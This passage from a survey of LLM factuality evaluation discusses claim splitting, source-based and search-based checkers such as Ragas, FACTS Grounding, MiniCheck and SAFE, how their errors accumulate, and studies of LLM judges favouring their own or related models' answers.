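These results need some caution because GPT-4o both extracted the claims and did most of the evaluation, and the researchers were testing their own method. They did check samples of 80 items by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. VeriScore is still used despite its gaps. For example, *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts its extraction procedure.

Newer models are better at extracting claims, according to *Peerify* (2026), which turned scientific peer-review comments into claims. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 0.915 and o4-mini 0.895, compared with 0.707 for the small open model Qwen3-4B. The difference was mostly in recall. If the reported precision of 0.889 is Qwen's, its F1 score implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. *Peerify* still used Qwen to build its benchmark because extraction needs a very large number of calls and the stronger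 models cost more. That is reasonable for collecting examples, but at that recall, a judge with the same extractor would leave about two-fifths of an answer's claims unchecked.

### When splitting helps the checker

Splitting should make checking easier, because a short claim is less likely to confuse the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker may pass an unsplit three-part claim when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. But splitting can also introduce the errors described above. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested which effect is larger.

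They had three checkers label texts as supported or unsupported, with and without splitting. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing. WiCE is another splitting method, and its dataset of Wikipedia claims has the same name:

| Text | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
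| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Wikipedia claims with the preceding sentences | MiniCheck | 55.5 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and long texts and harms strong checkers and short texts. They explain this with a simple model. Let $A(k)$ be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for the simpler claims. The search for evidence fails with probability $e_r$, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting and from the larger number of searches. Splitting then helps if

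$$A(k_d)(1 - E) > A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

Suppose $e_r$ is 0.05 and $E$ is 0.15. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80, its overall accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.68. If splitting raises a strong checker's accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.93, its overall accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.79.

Splitting short Wikipedia claims clearly hurt MiniCheck, lowering its score by 3 to 9 points. The evidence that splitting helps is weaker. AlignScore was barely better than guessing with or without it. The researchers made the longer Wikipedia texts by adding sentences but kept the original labels, so some labels may be wrong, and no method gained more than one point on these texts. Splitting did not always harm the stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini. It gained two points with VeriScore's 5.1 claims per answer but lost more than seven with FActScore's 8.7.

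Bad splits caused much of that loss. When GPT-4o looked for errors in the claims and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's method, but by only one point with VeriScore's.

Extra claims also hurt a text's result more in this test than in FActScore. The test combines the claims' scores with a harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low values, and counts the text as supported only if the result is above 0.5. If seven claims score 0.9 and the checker wrongly gives an eighth 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.45 and the whole text fails. The same mistake would lower FActScore's percentage by only an eighth. The loss of accuracy in this experiment therefore doesn't apply directly to scores that count supported claims.

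Later work suggests that whether splitting helps depends partly on the evidence given with each smaller claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about six points on one dataset when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence. Repeating the original claim's evidence for each smaller claim brought almost no gain. On another dataset, adding noisy smaller claims without their own evidence lowered macro-F1 by about seven points.

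*MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy as a checker when claims were split into two to four parts, but checking them cost two to four times as much. Splitting is probably a waste of money when a strong checker only has to pass or reject a short statement. For a long answer, it can still be worth the cost even if the overall verdict is no more accurate, because a developer can see which claims failed.

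## Checking each claim against a source

Once an answer has become a list of claims, the checker compares each of them with a source and returns a verdict.

### Three verdicts and two settings

The usual verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". "Not found" covers claims that the source neither confirms nor rules out. Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "not found" into "unsupported", which is reasonable if the answer should contain only material from the source.

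Counting "not found" as a pass is a serious mistake because it can give unsupported answers high scores. The evaluation tool DeepEval, for example, defines faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that answered from retrieved documents scored 0.893 to 0.902 on this measure, while a system without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for its claims to contradict.

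The checker can work with a supplied document or search for evidence itself. A supplied document tests faithfulness. An open search comes closer to testing truth, though the verdict is only as good as the pages it finds. Suppose the supplied document is a web page whose only statement about the book is "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein in London in 1816":

| Claim | Verdict against the page | In reality |
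|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* first appeared in London | Supported | True |
| *Frankenstein* first appeared in 1816 | Supported | False |
| *Frankenstein* first appeared in 1818 | Contradicted | True |
| A film of *Frankenstein* appeared in 1931 | Not found | True |

The claim about 1816 is faithful but false, while the claim about the film is true but unfaithful. A chatbot that explains a company's refund policy mostly needs to be faithful, because the policy document determines the correct answer. The claims in a research report need to be true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that checking such a report against its own citations skips every claim without a citation and passes claims whose cited paper is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

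### Ragas and retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and then write an answer from the passages they find, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed a faithfulness score for these systems. A model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt lists the statements and the retrieved passages, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support each statement. The score is the share of statements that pass, as in FActScore, but with the retrieved passages as the source. An answer that copies an irrelevant passage word for word gets a perfect 1.0, so Ragas has separate scores for whether the answer addresses the question and whether the passages are relevant.

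To test the score, Es and colleagues used 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the relevant passage and once without it, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. Ragas scores matched their choices in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when the same model was asked to give each answer a single score from 0 to 10, and 54% when it was asked to pick the better answer.

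The 95% comes from an easy test. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so the answer written without the passage must often have been guesswork. The test doesn't show whether Ragas can distinguish an answer with one unsupported claim from an answer with none, which is what a developer usually wants to know. It also used GPT-3.5 as the judge, which is long out of date.

### FACTS Grounding

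Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives each whole response one verdict. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. A response is graded accurate if the document supports everything in it that needs support, and inaccurate otherwise.

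Several judges grade each response, and the benchmark averages their scores to limit self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which has only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

The judges also check whether a response does what the user asked. If it doesn't, it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate. Without this check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if the user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply that it "faced challenges" is faithful to the annual report but doesn't explain the drop.

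In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 only 36.2%. All of these models now have successors, but newer models aren't reliably more faithful. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's summarization leaderboard, where GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6% in October 2026. The latest models from four leading developers all had higher rates, between 6.5% and 19.2%.

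The judges are the weak point of FACTS Grounding. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses with human labels. Their precision and recall figures imply these results:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful responses accepted | 83% | 73% |
| Unfaithful responses rejected | 49% | 68% |
| Exact match with human labels | 76% | 72% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 56% | 60% |

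People called 79% of these responses faithful, so a judge that accepted every response would have had a higher exact match than either judge on the panel. The researchers chose the judges by macro-F1 instead. On average, the two judges accepted 70% of the responses, nine points fewer than people did. The published scores may therefore be too low, and their margins of about two points don't account for the judges' errors.

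In the first version, GPT-4o accepted 98% of unfaithful responses with a prompt template modelled on the SimpleQA grader, but 32% with the best of the seven templates that Jacovi and colleagues tried.

### Small specialised checkers

Sending every claim to a large model is expensive, so developers also train small models just to check claims. The best known is the one from *MiniCheck*, published in 2024. GPT-4 wrote its training data. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. For the claim "Mary Shelley was 20 when *Frankenstein* appeared", these could be "Shelley was born in August 1797" and "*Frankenstein* appeared in January 1818". GPT-4 then wrote one document with both sentences and another with only one. The first document supports the claim and the other doesn't, although they look almost alike, so the small model has to learn to check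 every part of a claim.

The researchers trained the MiniCheck models on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset. They tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. The largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4.

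In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, these models hold the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The best, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.5% across eleven datasets. On the original ten it averages about 78%, less than four points above MiniCheck's score from two and a half years earlier.

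On one of the ten datasets, made up of news article summaries, MiniCheck's 69.9% is still higher than the scores of the six leading models. That dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so the lead may be luck. The labels may also lower scores. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that ambiguous and wrong labels in tests of fact-checkers can strongly affect how the checkers rank.

Hobbs and Hinson sell a system, also called GauntletScore, that combines three models. Two decision models check every claim, and a general frontier model joins in unless both confidently find the claim supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three agree. The system scored 79.51% on the full test, level with nimble-v4-max. They also compared it with its parts on a sample of 2,992 claims:

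| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The combined system and the frontier model alone differ by 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. The checkers differ much more in the kinds of errors they make. A decision model misses a third of unsupported claims but raises few false alarms, which suits a reviewer who would soon ignore a checker that flags too much. The stricter frontier model is better for a summary of a drug trial, where one wrong dose can do harm. Over the full test, the combined system's lead over decision model A grew with document length, from 0.8 points for documents under 200 words to 2.7 points for those of 800 words or more.

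### SAFE and open search

When the checker isn't given a source document, it has to find one. The best-known method for this is Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Facuality Evaluator), from 2024. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, checks that it is relevant to the question, writes Google queries, and decides whether the results support the claim. By default, SAFE runs five queries per claim, so an answer with 100 claims needs up to 500 searches.

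The original experiment compared SAFE with human annotators on roughly 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat, the two agreed on 72%. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 of them. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the annotators. The paper called its performance "superhuman", but AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. VentureBeat added that a real test would compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers.

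The numbers support Marcus. If the 100 cases are typical, the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all claims (76% of the 28% on which they disagreed with SAFE), which makes them a poor standard to beat. The re-examination covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistakes that SAFE and an annotator shared, and it doesn't give SAFE's actual accuracy.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran an independent test on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full access to the internet labelled each claim, and the majority decided:

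| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that fails. They attribute SAFE's lower agreement to Google's short snippets, which often lack context, and to repeated searches, which return duplicates and noise. But BAFE also gives every claim two chances to pass. That raises agreement when most claims are true, as they usually are in biographies by a recent model, but could let more errors through in a less accurate answer.

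SAFE does much worse on specialist material. Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* gives the new checker's accuracy as 83.4%, against 58.5% for the best traditional system. The comparison may overstate the new checker's advantage, because checkers in this project could challenge the benchmark's labels, and an auditor changed a label when the challenge was convincing.

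Allowing challenges was justified because specialists made many mistakes when they labeled claims only once. Specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims from their own fields, including some hidden test claims with known answers. They got only 60.8% of the test claims right. Four in five of these contained a planted error, so this figure mostly reflects errors the specialists missed. When they instead judged disputes between the existing label and a checker's evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. Low agreement between a checker and one-time human labels can therefore result from errors in the labels.

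### Why precision alone rewards short answers

Precision, the share of claims that pass, tends to fall as an answer gets longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision dropped from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. A developer who selects models by precision will therefore favour those that write shorter answers.

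The SAFE researchers' answer to this was F1@K, which also rewards an answer for the number of true claims. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $N$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a user would want. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is zero if no claim is supported. $R_K$ stands in for recall, the share of the wanted facts that the answer contains. Here are three invented answers to the same question:

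| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 | F1@178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Long | 120 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The short answer ranks first by precision and last by F1@K. Real models also ranked differently on the two metrics. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

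The choice of $K$ determines whether the medium or the long answer scores higher, and there is no standard value. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, so its scores can't be compared with F1@64 scores. F1@K also counts any supported claim towards recall, so an answer can reach $K$ with trivial facts and still leave out the one the user needed.

### Finding the evidence and using it

A checker that can't find the evidence for a true claim will reject it. FActScore looks at a single Wikipedia page, which is mostly why its agreement was only 70% in the test by Zhao and colleagues. For example, it marked the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because it checked only the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty, and the director is named on the film's own page.

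Even with the right page in hand, a checker may not find the right passage. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this with 1,738 claims from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Six models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Four were open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The figures are macro-F1, where random guessing gives 0.31:

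| What the checker receives with the claim and its date | Open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The passage that decides the matter | 0.67–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A long extract from that page | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same extracts, the question and the whole answer | 0.32–0.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

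Small checkers look almost as good as large ones in tests that supply the passage that settles the claim. The gap widens when the checker has to choose among pages. Real searches are harder still, because the extracts in these tests always included the passage if the annotators had found one.

Showing the open models the rest of the answer made their verdicts unreliable. One model labeled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, its date and the deciding passage, but 93% when also given the question and the answer. It apparently treated the added text as evidence, despite instructions not to. With a small checker, it is therefore safer to replace pronouns and add missing context when extracting the claims than to supply the whole answer.

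When sources conflict, the verdict depends on how the program combines them. MiniCheck checks a claim $c$ against each document $D_j$ separately and takes the best result:

$$\text{verdict}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if not. If one page dates *Frankenstein* to 1816 and nine date it to 1818, a claim that the novel dates from 1816 still passes. Niwa and colleagues reduced such conflicts by accepting evidence only from 1,397 approved web domains, including government sites and newspapers. They also attached a date to every label, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

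Taking the best result also fails when a claim needs several documents. If one page has Shelley's date of birth and another has the publication date, neither page alone supports the claim about her age. Giving the checker all the documents at once solves this in principle, but the checker still has to connect the facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters did much worse than larger models on claims that need several steps of reasoning.

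When a claim involves arithmetic, a program can do the last step of the check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

A checker may also use its memory instead of the source, just as some judges override a reference answer that conflicts with their memory. The first row of the table shows how well the models do from memory alone. Using memory may help in a test of truth, but in a test of faithfulness it lets through true claims that the document doesn't contain. A simple way to detect this is to delete the supporting passage and run the checker again, because a verdict that is still "supported" didn't come from the document.

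### How errors add up

Errors accumulate over claims as they do over the items of a checklist. If a checker is right about 95% of claims and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes no mistake on 20 claims is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so nearly two-thirds of the answers get at least one wrong verdict. To bring that down to one answer in 20, the checker would need an accuracy of 99.7% per claim.

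Actual checkers score below 95% on difficult claims. On the full LLM-AggreFact test, decision model A accepted 89.1% of supported claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, a completely faithful answer with 20 claims would have a 10% chance of passing without a false alarm. Errors actually tend to cluster, because one wrong page from the search can cause several wrong verdicts at once. As a result, more answers have no errors, but those that do have errors have more of them.

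A checker's mistakes affect a percentage score much less than they affect a rule that rejects any answer with an unsupported claim. If the checker judges 95% of claims correctly, its mistakes change the percentage of claims marked as supported by at most five points on average, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Errors may also be more common on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues separated claims that directly answer the question from those that add background. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the background claims.

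### True claims that mislead together

A checker that looks at one claim at a time can't detect when true claims are misleading together. For example, an answer might say, "Percy Shelley drowned in 1822. Mary Shelley published her first novel, *Frankenstein*, anonymously in London." Every claim is true, but many readers will conclude that the novel appeared after Percy's death, when it had appeared four years earlier.

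In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark called MontageLie from such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini split each one into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, the original summary puts a man's violence before a breakup, while the new one puts it after, which shifts the blame to the woman.

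The test measured how often a checker scored a correct summary higher than a shuffled one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read the whole summary and gave a single score, so splitting the text into claims removed most of the information that could have revealed the shuffling. The largest models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and current models may well do better when they read the whole text. A stronger model would hardly help FActScore, because the separate claims no longer show the order of events.

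The researchers' own method, DoveScore, extracts the order of events along with the claims and checks both against the source. It beat the other claim-based methods by more than 8%. Checking the order helps catch shuffled events but not omissions. An answer that says only "Some early readers thought that Percy Shelley had written *Frankenstein*" is true and easy to verify, but it will leave some readers believing that he wrote it.

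## Judges that favour answers like their own

A strong model may give its own answers high scores because they really are better. Self-preference is the part of the score that quality doesn't explain. To measure it, researchers compare the model's judgments with other judgments of the same answers, usually made by people. Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's in 70% of pairs. If people also prefer them in 70%, the judge's preference is justified, but if people prefer them in only 50%, the other 20 percentage points are self-preference.

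Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made this comparison with votes from Chatbot Arena. The table covers pairs in which GPT-4, the judge, had written one of the answers and people had picked a winner:

| | GPT-4 picks its own | GPT-4 picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 (87.6%) |
| People prefer the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 (12.4%) |
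| Total | 2,012 (89.9%) | 226 (10.1%) | 2,238 |

Wataoka and colleagues measure self-preference by how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer than when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs they thought it had won. In the pairs they thought it had lost, it agreed in only 42.5% and chose its own answer in the rest. The difference, 0.52, was the highest of eight judges. The bias looks much smaller across all pairs, where GPT-4 chose its own answer 89.9% of the time, only 2.3 points more often than people did.

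This measure probably exaggerates the bias, because it treats every human vote as correct. If people picked the worse answer at random in 10% of pairs, two people would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% on MT-Bench. Most of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, and even a judge that always picked the better answer would get a bias of 0.78.

### Recognition and predictability

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises that text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long out of date. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. It then compared its summaries with those written by the other models and by people, once to pick the better summary and once to pick its own.

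GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The models also overrated their own summaries, which the researchers could detect without human ratings by comparing the models' preferences. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with an average probability of 0.6, the two probabilities add up to 1.3. They would add up to 1 if the judges agreed, so at least one judge is overrating its own summaries.

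Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers take this as evidence that the training itself didn't distort the result. It could also mean that training makes a model more confident in general, which would raise both scores. The researchers don't regard the correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference.

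Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler cause, which is that judges like predictable text. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

Here $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to token $i$ given everything before it. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model chose tokens to which it assigned high probability.

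In tests, most of the six open judges preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six treated their own answers much like anyone else's, so authorship itself seemed to matter little. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

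Predictability doesn't explain all of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies preferences between languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

### Tests with checkable answers

Maths and coding problems avoid the noise in human votes, because a program can check which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and code. The researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

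When strong judges favoured their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If only one answer in each of 100 pairs is correct, and the model's own answer is correct in 96 of them, it might choose its own answer in 95 of those 96 pairs and in three of the other four. It would then have chosen its own answer 98 times and been right 95 times, or about 97%.

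The 86% still doesn't prove self-preference. A judge that believes *Frankenstein* appeared in 1816 will prefer its own answer "1816" to a rival's "1818", but it would also prefer "1816" from anyone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. For question $x$, the excess is

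$$\Delta(x) = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge picks the first answer over the second, $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer, $o_K$ is the other model's wrong answer and $o_R$ is the correct one. On tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" means that other language models rated the answer as the worse of the two. Here are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess, in percentage points |
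|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On average, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Panickssery and colleagues had originally found that GPT-4 preferred its own summaries, but with the control, GPT-4 was more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than its own.

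The average makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for some judges. The paper reports a result that turns negative as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the smaller reductions for judges that kept much of their bias. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured bias on maths, general knowledge and code, though the maths result is based on only 20 questions. The control may also remove too much, because a judge may favour a substitute answer from a related model for the same reasons it favours its own, and the subtraction then hides that part of the bias.

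The two studies also disagree about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some judges but increased the bias of several Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without reducing its bias towards its own answers when it can't find the right one.

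### Favouring related models

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measure favouritism towards relatives as well. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained people graded them on the same criteria. A regression then splits each judge's score $\tilde{S}$ into parts:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{related}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

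$S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is in general, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The terms in brackets are 1 if the judge or another model from its family wrote the answer, and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the criterion and random error. If people rate two answers equally but the judge gives its own 0.95 and an unrelated model's 0.93, the extra 0.02 counts towards $\gamma_j$.

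GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were only around 0.02, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about that far apart, so the effects could change which of the two ranks first.

The human scores are a weak point because agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. If noisy ratings miss real differences in quality, a judge's higher score for a better answer can appear as favouritism in the regression. The main results still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families.

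### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's output. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student can pick up the stronger model's style along with its knowledge, and that a related judge then scores that style more highly.

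"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of Mistral 7B, called a student, was trained on each model's answers, and the three large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score for two judges measures how far, in percentage terms, each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If there are no ties, Gemini's student gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is also 20% above the average and the leakage score is 20%.

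The researchers distinguish three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. They tested these with data and judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the generator had itself learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with new prompts | 22.3% |
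| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The inheritance result is the most troubling for benchmarks, because the judge's preference was almost as strong after two rounds of training. The low score in the last row offers only limited reassurance, because the judges there were old and weak. A judge that often guesses pushes every win rate towards 50%, which brings the leakage score close to zero.

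Leakage also varied by pair. It was large between GPT-4o and Gemini and between Llama and Gemini, but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Either those two judges had little bias towards their own students, or they favoured the same features. The main experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

Judges could favour their students without recognising them. When asked to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three large models had trained a student with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers contained traces of their origin. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%, which fits a preference for familiar text better than self-recognition.

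Leakage grew with the share of generated answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. It fell to 5.2% when the large models chose between the student's answers during training instead of writing their own.

### Newer models

Newer and stronger judges aren't reliably fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models. Stronger models were often as biased as weaker ones, or more so.

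"Equally good" is approximate here, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Human experts agreed with how pairs were classified, as equal or unequal, in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a justified preference for better answers.

Having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This is easy to try because it requires only a new prompt.

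### Using a judge from another family

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using one model family only for judging, so that no judge grades its own answers or those of closely related models. This is most useful when a benchmark ranks models from competing companies, because even a small bonus for one family can change the order.

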